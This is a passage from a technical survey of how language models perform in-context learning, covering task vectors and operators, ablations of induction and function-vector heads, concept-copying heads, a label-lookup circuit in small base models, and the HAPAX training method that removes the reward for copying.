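A rank-one matrix can't swap two different vectors unless one is the negative of the other. If $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, then $y = cx$ for some number $c$, because all of $W$'s outputs lie along one line. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and has to return $x$, so $c$ must be 1, which means $W$ copies $x$, or −1, which means it reverses the sign of $x$.

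Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that went in both directions, such as a prompt containing both "a → A" and "B → b". With ten examples, the model switched the case correctly every time. With a task vector, it scored 91% when every letter had to become a capital, 99% when every letter had to become lower case, and 55% when the prompt mixed the two. On the mixed prompt, it could produce the right letter but not reliably in the right case. On a mixture of English-to-Italian and Italian-to-English translation, the vector achieved 47%, compared with 70% from examples. The vector did better on copying letters (98%) and giving antonyms (73%). Dong and colleagues treat these as the two exceptions because they see an antonym as something like a word vector with its sign reversed.

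The results fit the theory, but the proof doesn't apply directly to a real language model. Llama-7B has many nonlinear layers after the insertion point, and these could in principle respond to a single vector meaning "switch the case". The vectors extracted in the experiment don't work this way, but some other vector might.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, a preprint, replaced the fixed vector with a change that depends on the input. They started from an exact description of how examples alter the output of an attention head:

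$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output with examples, $u'$ is its output if it couldn't attend to them, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls outside the examples, and $b$ is the contribution of the examples. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the examples, $w$ is 0.3. The researchers averaged $w$ and $b$ over 32 prompts and applied the averages in runs without examples. They call the result a task operator. Although $w$ and $b$ stay fixed, $w$ multiplies the head's current output, so the operator's effect depends on the input.

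They compared it with task vectors and function vectors on four models. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to capitals | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
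| Remove duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |

Fixed vectors were nearly as good as examples for converting text to capitals, but they recovered little of the ability to reverse a sequence. Results also varied by model, as the function vector removed duplicates fairly well in Qwen3-8B but reached only 2.3% in Llama 3.1 8B.

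A task vector doesn't adapt to the input, and it changes only one position. The operator also acts on the rest of the query and on the tokens the model generates, which explains part of its advantage. In Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues got 39.1% on reversal when they applied the operator everywhere, but only 7.8% when they limited it to the fixed template words of the prompt. The operator's success supports the view that examples have a consistent effect on the model's computation. But the operator needs a number and a vector for every head at many positions, so its success is not evidence that the model compresses every task into one compact representation.

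### Removing induction heads and function-vector heads

Patching shows only that a vector is enough to produce a behaviour. To find out what few-shot accuracy depends on, researchers have to ablate the heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that removing induction heads significantly reduced few-shot performance.

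Yin and Steinhardt at first found much the same in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more, especially in the larger models. The gap between the two effects narrowed as they removed more heads, perhaps because the two sets of heads increasingly overlapped.

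They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score measured the head's attention on repeated random tokens. They computed the function-vector score with the method of Todd and colleagues on 26 tasks, and kept 19 other tasks for measuring accuracy. They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be one to three of the top 20 or so.

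But the scores were not independent. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked high for induction but not at the very top, around the 90th to 95th percentile of the model's heads. Induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations with what they call "exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% for the function-vector score. For example, if three of the 50 strongest induction heads were also among the top function-vector heads, they would spare those three and remove the heads ranked 51st to 53rd instead. When they removed function-vector heads, they likewise spared the top 2% of induction heads.

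When the experiment left in place the heads that scored high on both measures, removing the other induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters had about the same effect on few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing the other function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. This suggests that the harm from removing induction heads in the first experiment came mainly from heads that scored high on both measures. In the smallest model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects.

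The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues could therefore have been right that induction heads are important for how models benefit from longer context, even if few-shot performance in larger models doesn't depend on those heads.

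### What the ablations leave open

The comparison favors function-vector heads because of how the researchers selected them. They scored function-vector heads by how much changing their output improves the model's answers on few-shot tasks, and induction heads by where they attend in random text. We would therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem, but a head that helps with 26 tasks will probably help with others too.

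The small effect of removing induction heads is more informative, though it also depends on how the heads were scored. The induction score measured only attention, so some of the removed heads may match prefixes without copying, like those Olsson and colleagues found. If many of them do, the experiment would underestimate the effect of the heads that do copy.

The 2% cut-off, which Yin and Steinhardt adopted from earlier work by Todd and colleagues, is also arbitrary. It selects only one of the 48 heads in the smallest Pythia, and 24 of the 1,200 in the largest GPT-2. A head just below the cut-off is excluded even if it is almost as strong as the heads above it. Most function-vector heads have fairly high induction scores, so removing only those outside the top 2% for induction still removes heads that do some induction. The ablations therefore don't completely separate the two mechanisms,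 although they do separate the most specialised heads.

The remaining heads may also act as backups. When the researchers removed induction heads with exclusion, they kept the heads that scored highly on both measures, and these few might do enough matching and copying to keep few-shot accuracy steady. The near-random result therefore shows that the model can do without the removed heads, but not that it can do without induction. One could test this by removing the specialised induction heads and the shared heads separately, then together. If removing both did more damage than the sum of the separate effects, each group was probably compensating for the loss of the other.

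The choice of tasks affects the answer too. Yin and Steinhardt averaged accuracy over 19 natural-language tasks, including four in which the model must track which property belongs to which person or thing. Removing induction heads can affect such an average about as much as removing random heads, yet greatly reduce accuracy on one of the tasks. Bajaj and colleagues found a task that depends heavily on induction heads, list recall, where removing them from the instruction-trained Llama did far more damage than removing random heads. A set of tests with more extractive tasks might therefore give a different overall ranking, so the existing results support conclusions only about the tasks tested.

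### Models that reuse their layers

In the preprint *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion ablations in models that reach their depth in different ways. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights from the start of training. A grown model starts with a few layers and adds copies of some of them at intervals, and the copies then train independently. A looped model applies the same layers, with the same weights, several times in one run.

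The main comparison used an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers, a grown model that started with four layers and reached 36, and a looped model that applied one block of eight layers twice. The looped model had 28 distinct layers, so it also performed 36 layers of computation. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results.

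In all three models, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Yin and Steinhardt's main result therefore held in new models, including two with unusual designs. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, removing induction heads reduced both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

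The effect of removing heads also depended on a token's position in the text. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads grew as the text went on. In the grown and looped models, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads remained more important. The growing contribution of induction heads makes sense, because later tokens have more preceding text to match.

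The grown model finished training with higher induction scores than the ordinary one, so removing the top 9% of its heads may have removed a larger number of effective induction heads. That could explain the larger effect, which would not necessarily mean that the model relied more on each head. This explanation works less well for the looped model, whose strongest heads had induction scores close to those of the ordinary model. The main comparison also used only one 3-billion-parameter model of each kind. Kapl and colleagues found that the relative effect of removing function-vector heads varied between models and sizes, so the exact balance may not generalise.

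### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Even if a trained model doesn't need specialised induction heads for few-shot tasks, it may have needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads in seven Pythia models across eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end.

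Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, and kept improving throughout training. The models didn't yet have strong function-vector heads, so the early improvement can't have come from them. It may have come from induction heads or from some other change at the same stage. Function-vector heads may explain more of the later improvement, since accuracy kept rising as their scores rose, but this is only a correlation.

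Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, comparable to those of specialised induction heads. Over the rest of training, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended up as specialised induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, induction is a simple way for the model to use its context, and some heads later develop a more effective mechanism from it. The conjecture explains why induction heads turn into function-vector heads rather than the reverse, and why removing pure induction heads has so little effect on a fully trained model. It doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. Those heads evidently didn't go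 through an induction stage, although they might still have depended on other heads that did.

Yin and Steinhardt also considered the possibility that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. The induction score of such a head could fall as it starts to do other things, even if it never stops doing induction. They think the exclusion experiment counts against this, because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still lowers accuracy. But many of those heads could have ranked in the top tenth for induction while falling outside the top 2%, so the evidence against a combined mechanism is not very strong.

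Alternatively, the change may have little to do with copying itself. Both kinds of head have to find relevant earlier positions and bring information from them to the current one, so training may easily adapt a head that has learned to do this for induction to other uses. Induction would then be a convenient starting point, but models might be able to reach the same result another way.

Kapl and colleagues grew their models by copying earlier layers, so they could trace each final head to an ancestor in the original four layers. The 12 strongest induction heads came from only four ancestors, and ten of them came from two heads that were already strong before the first copying. Function-vector heads again appeared later, and six of the top 12 came from two ancestors. This shows that growing a model can multiply heads it already has, but not that induction heads become function-vector heads,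 since every head in the added layers must descend from an earlier one.

To test their conjecture, Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues ran a related training experiment, but they removed much of the reward for copying and did not intervene on the heads themselves.

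## Can a model copy by meaning instead of exact match?

In the film-review prompt, only the examples link "foo" to complaints and "bar" to praise. To label "I wanted my money back" as "foo", a model might attend to "foo" and pass it on directly, or it might first build an internal vector that pairs complaints with "foo". That vector would still have to identify "foo", and this information can only come from the earlier token. So when the labels are invented, some part of the model has to carry the answer over from the prompt.

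Programmers often use "foo" and "bar" as placeholder names, so a model may be slightly more likely to output one of them regardless of the reviews' content. Experimenters can cancel out this bias by swapping the two labels in half of the prompts.

The argument doesn't explain how the model chooses which label to copy. Exact-match induction can't choose between the labels, and the query shares no words with "A joyless slog", so the choice has to depend on what the reviews mean.

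### Matching and output are separate steps

Where a head attends is separate from what it passes on, so a head could match by meaning and still copy literally. Suppose earlier heads marked "foo" with "preceded by a complaint" and "bar" with "preceded by praise", instead of the preceding token's identity. At the final colon, the head's query would represent "complaint". If "foo" scored 3, "bar" scored 0 and we ignore all other tokens, the head would put $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95%, of its attention on "foo". It would then pass on the identity of "foo", just as an induction head does.

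Evidence from a simpler task suggests that a large model separates the two steps. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on sequences of random tokens that followed one of two rules. Under the ABA rule the third item repeats the first, as in "cup pen cup", and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

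The researchers then compared pairs of prompts with the same answer. For instance, an ABA prompt could end with "hat key" and an ABB prompt with "key hat". The answer to both is "hat", which is the first item in the ABA prompt and the second in the ABB prompt. They moved activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. The answer would stay the same if an activation carried the word "hat", but change to "key" if it carried the role "second item". Some heads in the middle layers pushed the answer towards "key", so they carried the role. Yang and colleagues call these symbolic induction heads.

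A different patching test identified retrieval heads in later layers, which attend to the item in the predicted role and output the token itself. The model thus predicts a role first and then copies a token. The preprint *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on the task also developed heads that assign roles to tokens. Those with small vocabularies and few rules relied on simple token statistics at first and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training.

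The roles in these tasks depend on which tokens are identical, not on what they mean. The experiments therefore show that a model can select a token by its abstract role and copy it literally, but not that it can match two differently worded complaints.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A head can also pass on abstract information. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that pass on the meaning of a whole word, which the rest of the model then expresses in tokens. They call these concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

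Their method relies on words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They put such a word after a series of random tokens and then repeated the series. At the end of the repeat, a token induction head should make "w" more likely. A head that carries the whole word should also help the model predict "ax" one step later. The concept-copying score of a head is therefore

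$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Bigl(P\bigl(c_2 \mid \tilde{p},\; a := a(p)\bigr) - P\bigl(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other terms, and $c_2$ is the second token of the term $c$. The intact prompt is $p$, and $\tilde{p}$ is the same prompt with its first half replaced by other random tokens, so there is nothing to copy. The expression $a := a(p)$ means that the researchers replaced the head's output at the position just before the term with its output from the intact prompt. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens instead of terms and measured the probability of the first token.

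Few heads scored highly on both measures, and the two kinds attended to different parts of a word. When Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads attended to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token.

Each concept head had only a tiny effect. The strongest one in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by just 0.0011. Better evidence comes from ablating many heads together. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words or nonsense strings, then most of a second list that repeated the items, translated them, or gave synonyms or antonyms. The models had to supply the last item of the second list.

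Without its strongest token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms and antonyms. Without its strongest concept heads, it became much worse at those three tasks but could still copy nonsense. It could copy English words in both cases, presumably because either kind of head is enough for that.

Removing token heads also changed how the models repeated sentences. The researchers showed Llama 2 two copies of a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The intact model repeated it exactly. With 32 token heads removed, the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and paraphrased the rest. In a similar test with Python code, Llama 3 replaced a loop with different code that did the same thing. The other models didn't produce a correct paraphrase of the code. The researchers chose to remove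 32 heads because that caused paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

Concept heads also seem to carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the language of the answer to English but not its meaning. Doing the same with the Spanish-to-Italian and Japanese-to-Chinese prompts did not change the language.

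The separation was less clear in two of the models. Removing token heads from Pythia also reduced its accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, and removing concept heads from OLMo 2 reduced its accuracy on nonsense. Pythia had trained on far less text than the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

These results complicate the comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt used random tokens to find induction heads, a test that would miss many concept heads, so their ablations may have left much of the copying by meaning intact. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head, although concept and function-vector scores were only weakly correlated overall.

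When the labels are invented, the model has to recognise that two reviews have a similar meaning, but it has to output the label "foo" exactly, since a paraphrase would be wrong.

### What the model stores at a label

Before the work on concept heads, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Label Words are Anchors* that models gather information about each example at its label. When they blocked the labels in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to the text before them in the first five layers, the models' answers changed greatly. Blocking this attention in the last five layers had little effect. The results were similar with labels unrelated in meaning to the classes. In later layers, the label that received more attention from the final position was usually the one the model chose. This attention result is a correlation, and neither it nor the blocking result shows exactly what information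 the model stores at the labels.

The preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) proposes a detailed answer for sentences with invented labels. In its main example, "bar" follows a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter, while "foo" follows a description of an evening with old friends. The model then has to label "I would not go back to that place", and the right answer is "bar". Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are base models (models without instruction training) with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

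In their account, each label token ends up carrying both its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers add the class by attending from the label back to the sentence. When the model reaches the query, "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the query's class, and copy them. The class affects the keys, and the label's identity affects the values, which are the vectors $W_V x_j$ that a head passes on.

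Gao and Gao tested this by changing the labels and the sentences separately. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

The label-swap test exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. In Qwen, this lowered the margin by 7.18 nats, which reversed the model's preference. A second run used the original prompt and replaced only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, with those from the swapped prompt. This produced 86% of the effect. For the eight most selective readers, replacing the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while replacing the keys raised it by 0.56 nats. The label's identity therefore acts through the values.

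Replacing both keys and values at the labels in every layer reproduced the whole effect, but that result is uninformative. Because the two prompts differ only at the labels, this replacement must reproduce the swapped run in any transformer, even an untrained one. Gao and Gao prove this and base their conclusions on the narrower replacements.

The sentence-swap test kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, which lowered Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing what later heads read at the labels in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. The main text attributes this figure to the keys alone, but the results table lists keys and values together. For the eight most selective readers, replacing the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and replacing the values raised it by 0.10, so the sentence's class acts through the keys.

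Replacing the sentence with a different one from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the readers seem to match on class rather than on how closely the query resembles a particular sentence.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of swapping the labels (nats) | −7.18 | −5.55 | −4.92 |
| Effect of swapping one sentence (nats) | −2.87 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
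| Share of a class change that passes through twenty readers | 57–60% | all | 45–54% |

The effect of swapping a sentence was much smaller in the other two models, though the prompt samples also differed. In Llama, most of the effect came from the middle layers, as expected if writer heads add the class there. But Llama's total effect was only 0.23 nats, so it is much weaker evidence about the keys than the effect in Qwen.

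### How the readers find the label

About ninety heads in Qwen act as readers. They resemble induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of the identity of a token. If $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt and $n$ is the number whose class matches the query, the attention that a reader gives to the matching labels is approximately

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

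Here $L$ is the head's score for a matching label, where a label that doesn't match scores 0, and $r$ stands for the rest of the prompt. $S$ is the score for the first token, which serves as an "attention sink". Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, and many heads attend to the first token.

Most text doesn't contain labelled examples, so the models need a way to keep the readers inactive. In Qwen, the readers are active mainly when some label has appeared more than once. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated tokens, and other heads pass this information to the final position, where it gates the readers by lowering the attention sink's score. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without a repeated label, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to that of matching labels in three of the strongest readers.

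Suppose that two of four labels match, with $L = 1.5$, $r = 1$ and $S = 4$. The reader gives the matching labels 13% of its attention. If the gate lowers $S$ to 1, that share rises to 61%. The increase comes from the sink receiving much less attention, since the head's ability to match classes hasn't changed.

The models answered correctly about 20% of the time with one example of each class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. The film-review prompt uses each label once, so it would probably be too short for a model like Qwen. Llama depends less on repetition. It still produced a label for 67% of prompts in which no label was repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen.

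Gao and Gao also trained transformers with 3.4 million parameters to see why a gate might develop. When copying the matching label was always correct in training, the models learned the task without a gate. Five other models were trained on data where copying was useful only if a label had repeated. Four of them learned the task, and all four developed a gate. This supports the idea that a gate develops when copying at the wrong time hurts performance in training. However, these models were over a thousand times smaller than Qwen and weren't trained on natural text.

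Another 24 heads in Qwen, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the probability of the most recent label. The readers give more attention to later labels, so without the brakes the model favours whichever label came last. Removing the brakes nonetheless raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads. The brakes make the answer depend less on the order of the examples, but also make the model less confident in the correct label.

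### How much the circuit explains

To measure how much of the effect passes through the readers, Gao and Gao paired each prompt with a version in which one sentence belonged to the other class. They then ran the original prompt but replaced the outputs of twenty readers at the final position with those from the changed prompt. In Qwen, this lowered the margin by 1.08 nats out of a total effect of 1.80 when the labels were rare words, and by 0.54 out of 0.95 when they were labels like "foo". The twenty readers therefore carried about 60% of the effect in Qwen, compared with all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

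No single reader was necessary. Removing the most important one lowered Qwen's margin by 0.09 nats, while removing twenty lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao point out that no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a larger margin needs many heads. But when they removed 17 of the 20 readers and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, they recovered only part of the loss. The removed readers must have carried information that the other three lacked. It remains unclear why training divides the task among so many readers.

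They also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough. At the final position, they kept 79 heads and the late MLPs and replaced the outputs of all other heads. Roughly half to three-quarters of the margin remained, depending on the labels and the replacement values. Keeping 189 heads gave a higher margin than the intact model, because many of the omitted heads had been lowering it. But 189 is about a sixth of Qwen's heads, so the "circuit" is not a small part of the model. The test also left the earlier positions unchanged, so it doesn't show that these heads can build the information stored at the labels.

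Several of their predictions failed. They fitted the attention formula to prompts with 12 examples, and it worked fairly well for prompts with fewer examples per class. For 18 examples, they had set a limit of 0.07 on the median error, but the error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. When a prompt had more matching labels, the labels mostly shared the same total amount of attention, which the formula doesn't predict. They also expected that training Qwen further on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, but the brakes stayed about the same. After this training, removing the readers did about three times as much damage as before.

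The link between repeated labels and the gate is also incomplete. Removing the heads that detect repetition eliminated only about half the difference in the gate signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing these heads shifted the signal in the expected direction but didn't change the answers as expected.

The account covers short sentences in two classes, with up to 12 examples. When the labels are meaningful words, much of the model's preference comes from what those words mean and doesn't pass through this circuit. The circuit also works only for classes that the model already represents. The models couldn't learn to label words by their third letter or by whether their length was odd or even, and Gao and Gao found no simple representation of these properties at the final position. When they added a class signal by hand at both the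 labels and the query, accuracy on such tasks rose from 50% to 71%, so the readers could use a class that the model had failed to represent.

### Tasks that don't require choosing an example

In other tasks, the final position gathers information from the examples without favouring those that resemble the query. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied five tasks in Google's Gemma 2, mostly in its 2-billion-parameter version. The tasks were naming capitals, naming a person's sport, forming the past tense, capitalising words and copying words. The researchers traced how information flowed by replacing the keys and values that one position reads from another with those from a prompt of random words.

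The researchers first restricted the model so that each example's answer received information only from its own input, and the final position combined the results. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitals and capitalisation tasks. When they also let examples receive information from earlier ones, the model recovered at least 90% of its normal accuracy with ten examples. They call the exchange between examples "contextualisation" and the final combination "aggregation".

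Contextualisation mattered more when examples were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so an example with this verb could equally show the copying task. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model was 95% accurate, compared with 56% when examples couldn't exchange information. The improvement seemed to come mostly from the unambiguous examples, whose representations changed when ambiguous ones were present and then had more influence on the answer.

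Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether the final position attends more to examples that resemble the query. They replaced the keys or queries used in aggregation with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks, with either three or ten examples. Gao and Gao found the opposite, as their readers depend on a match between the query and the stored class.

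The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the capitals prompt, every example shows the same relation, so the model can combine them all without choosing between them. In the review prompt, half of the examples have a label that is wrong for the query, so combining them equally would give no answer. But the two studies also used different models, so a proper comparison would test both kinds of prompt on the same model.

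### What remains of the disagreement

When the labels are invented, the output comes from the prompt, as in the copying account, but the model needs an internal representation to select it, as in the rival account. The accounts still differ on whether the model represents the whole rule, such as "complaints are foo and praise is bar", or only stores a class with each label and looks up a match.

Gao and Gao favour the lookup explanation and found no step that resembled fitting a rule. But a substantial part of the effect in Qwen and Llama didn't pass through the twenty readers they tested, so other mechanisms may also be involved. Lookup and rule fitting also predict the same answers in this setting. If every complaint in the prompt has the label "foo", a model that looks up complaints will label a new one "foo", as it would if it had learned the rule.

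These models can attach a new label to a class they already represent, but their failures on third letters and word lengths suggest that they didn't learn new classes from the examples in the prompts alone.

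## Does richer in-context learning develop when training discourages copying?

Most of the evidence so far comes from fully trained models. It shows what those models use to do a task, which may differ from what they needed in order to learn it.

Ablating parts of a trained model can mislead us about what it needed in order to learn. Removing heads that the model no longer uses does no harm, even if it couldn't have learned without them. But copying helps predict ordinary text so often that a model may also build other abilities on its copying circuit just because the circuit is there. Removing the circuit would then ruin those abilities, even though a model without it could have learned them another way.

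Şahin and colleagues trained a language model so that it gained nothing from copying, then tested whether it could still do few-shot tasks. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. They published a first version in November 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. For the EMNLP 2026 conference, they changed the title to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* and drew a more cautious conclusion.

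### How HAPAX discourages copying

Ordinary training averages the loss over every position in the text. HAPAX leaves out a position if the token there and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context window. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the set of omitted positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of remaining positions:

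$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In "the cat sat . the cat ran", the rule omits only the second "cat", because the pair "the cat" has already occurred. The second "the" still counts, because it follows a full stop and the first one didn't. So does "ran", because the earlier "cat" was followed by "sat". The omitted token stays in the text, so the model can still attend to it.

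Inductive copying would predict "sat" at position 7, where the right answer is "ran". HAPAX keeps such positions in the loss, so it penalizes wrong copies as well as removing the reward for correct ones. If an induction head raises the probability of "sat" there from 0.01 to 0.36, the probability of every other token, including "ran", falls by about a third, which adds 0.44 nats to the loss. In ordinary training, many successful copies outweigh such errors, but HAPAX counts only the errors.

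The main experiment compared two models with a billion parameters each, one with ordinary training and one with HAPAX. Both started from the same random weights and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. HAPAX omitted 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%, from the loss.

Exact matching misses some opportunities to copy. For example, the model has separate tokens for "National" with and without a leading space, but their vectors are very similar. The researchers therefore trained a stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, which omits a position if both tokens in the pair are similar to those in an earlier pair. It counts two tokens as similar if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The two versions of "National" score 0.84. This variant omitted 52.5% of tokens, including many that had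 little to do with copying, and the researchers treat it as a stress test.

A third model controlled for the smaller number of tokens in the loss. Its training omitted a random 31.7% of positions in each context. After 5,000 training steps, its loss on new text was 2.70 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. HAPAX's much higher loss therefore came from which positions it omitted, not how many. The control ended about a quarter of the way through training, so it can't show whether random omission would have affected the final few-shot accuracy.

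### Attempts to suppress the heads directly

Before developing HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried a method close to Yin and Steinhardt's proposal to remove induction heads during training. In a model with 160 million parameters, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as a normally trained model. When they also reset the optimizer's running statistics for those heads, training stalled.

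They also tried adding the average prefix-matching score to the loss as a penalty. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model learned to behave differently on those sequences but still copied in natural text. When they computed it on the training text, the scores fell, but the model kept copying by attending to a position next to the usual one. Training kept producing copying in some form as long as it improved the predictions, so the researchers changed what training rewarded instead of trying to change the heads directly.

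### How much copying remained

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% lower. When the repeated text came from Wikipedia, the HAPAX model became less accurate as training continued. It seems to have learned not to repeat text, which is expected if only failed copies affect the loss.

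HAPAX also did worse on extractive tasks. On tasks like "foil car purple: foil", where the answer is the first of three words, the ordinary model's accuracy was 94.9% and HAPAX's was 19.1%. Choosing one of the three words at random would have scored 33%. But when the task was to pick out the colour from a list of three words, the ordinary model scored 63.4% and HAPAX scored 60.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

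In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Many of the HAPAX heads that still matched prefixes didn't copy. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the right token less likely, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

Some prefix matching may persist because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the parts of a word split into several tokens. Later heads can then use the output of these heads to match prefixes. To test this, the researchers took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The increase is small, but the heads that responded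 most were among the top five in the ordinary model at the end of training. Some heads therefore seem to have a slight tendency to match prefixes before any training.

### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

The researchers tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. On average, the two models did about equally well on standard prompts, and HAPAX did better on target-excluded prompts, in which no example has the same answer as the query. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

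| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, target-excluded | HAPAX, target-excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
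| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

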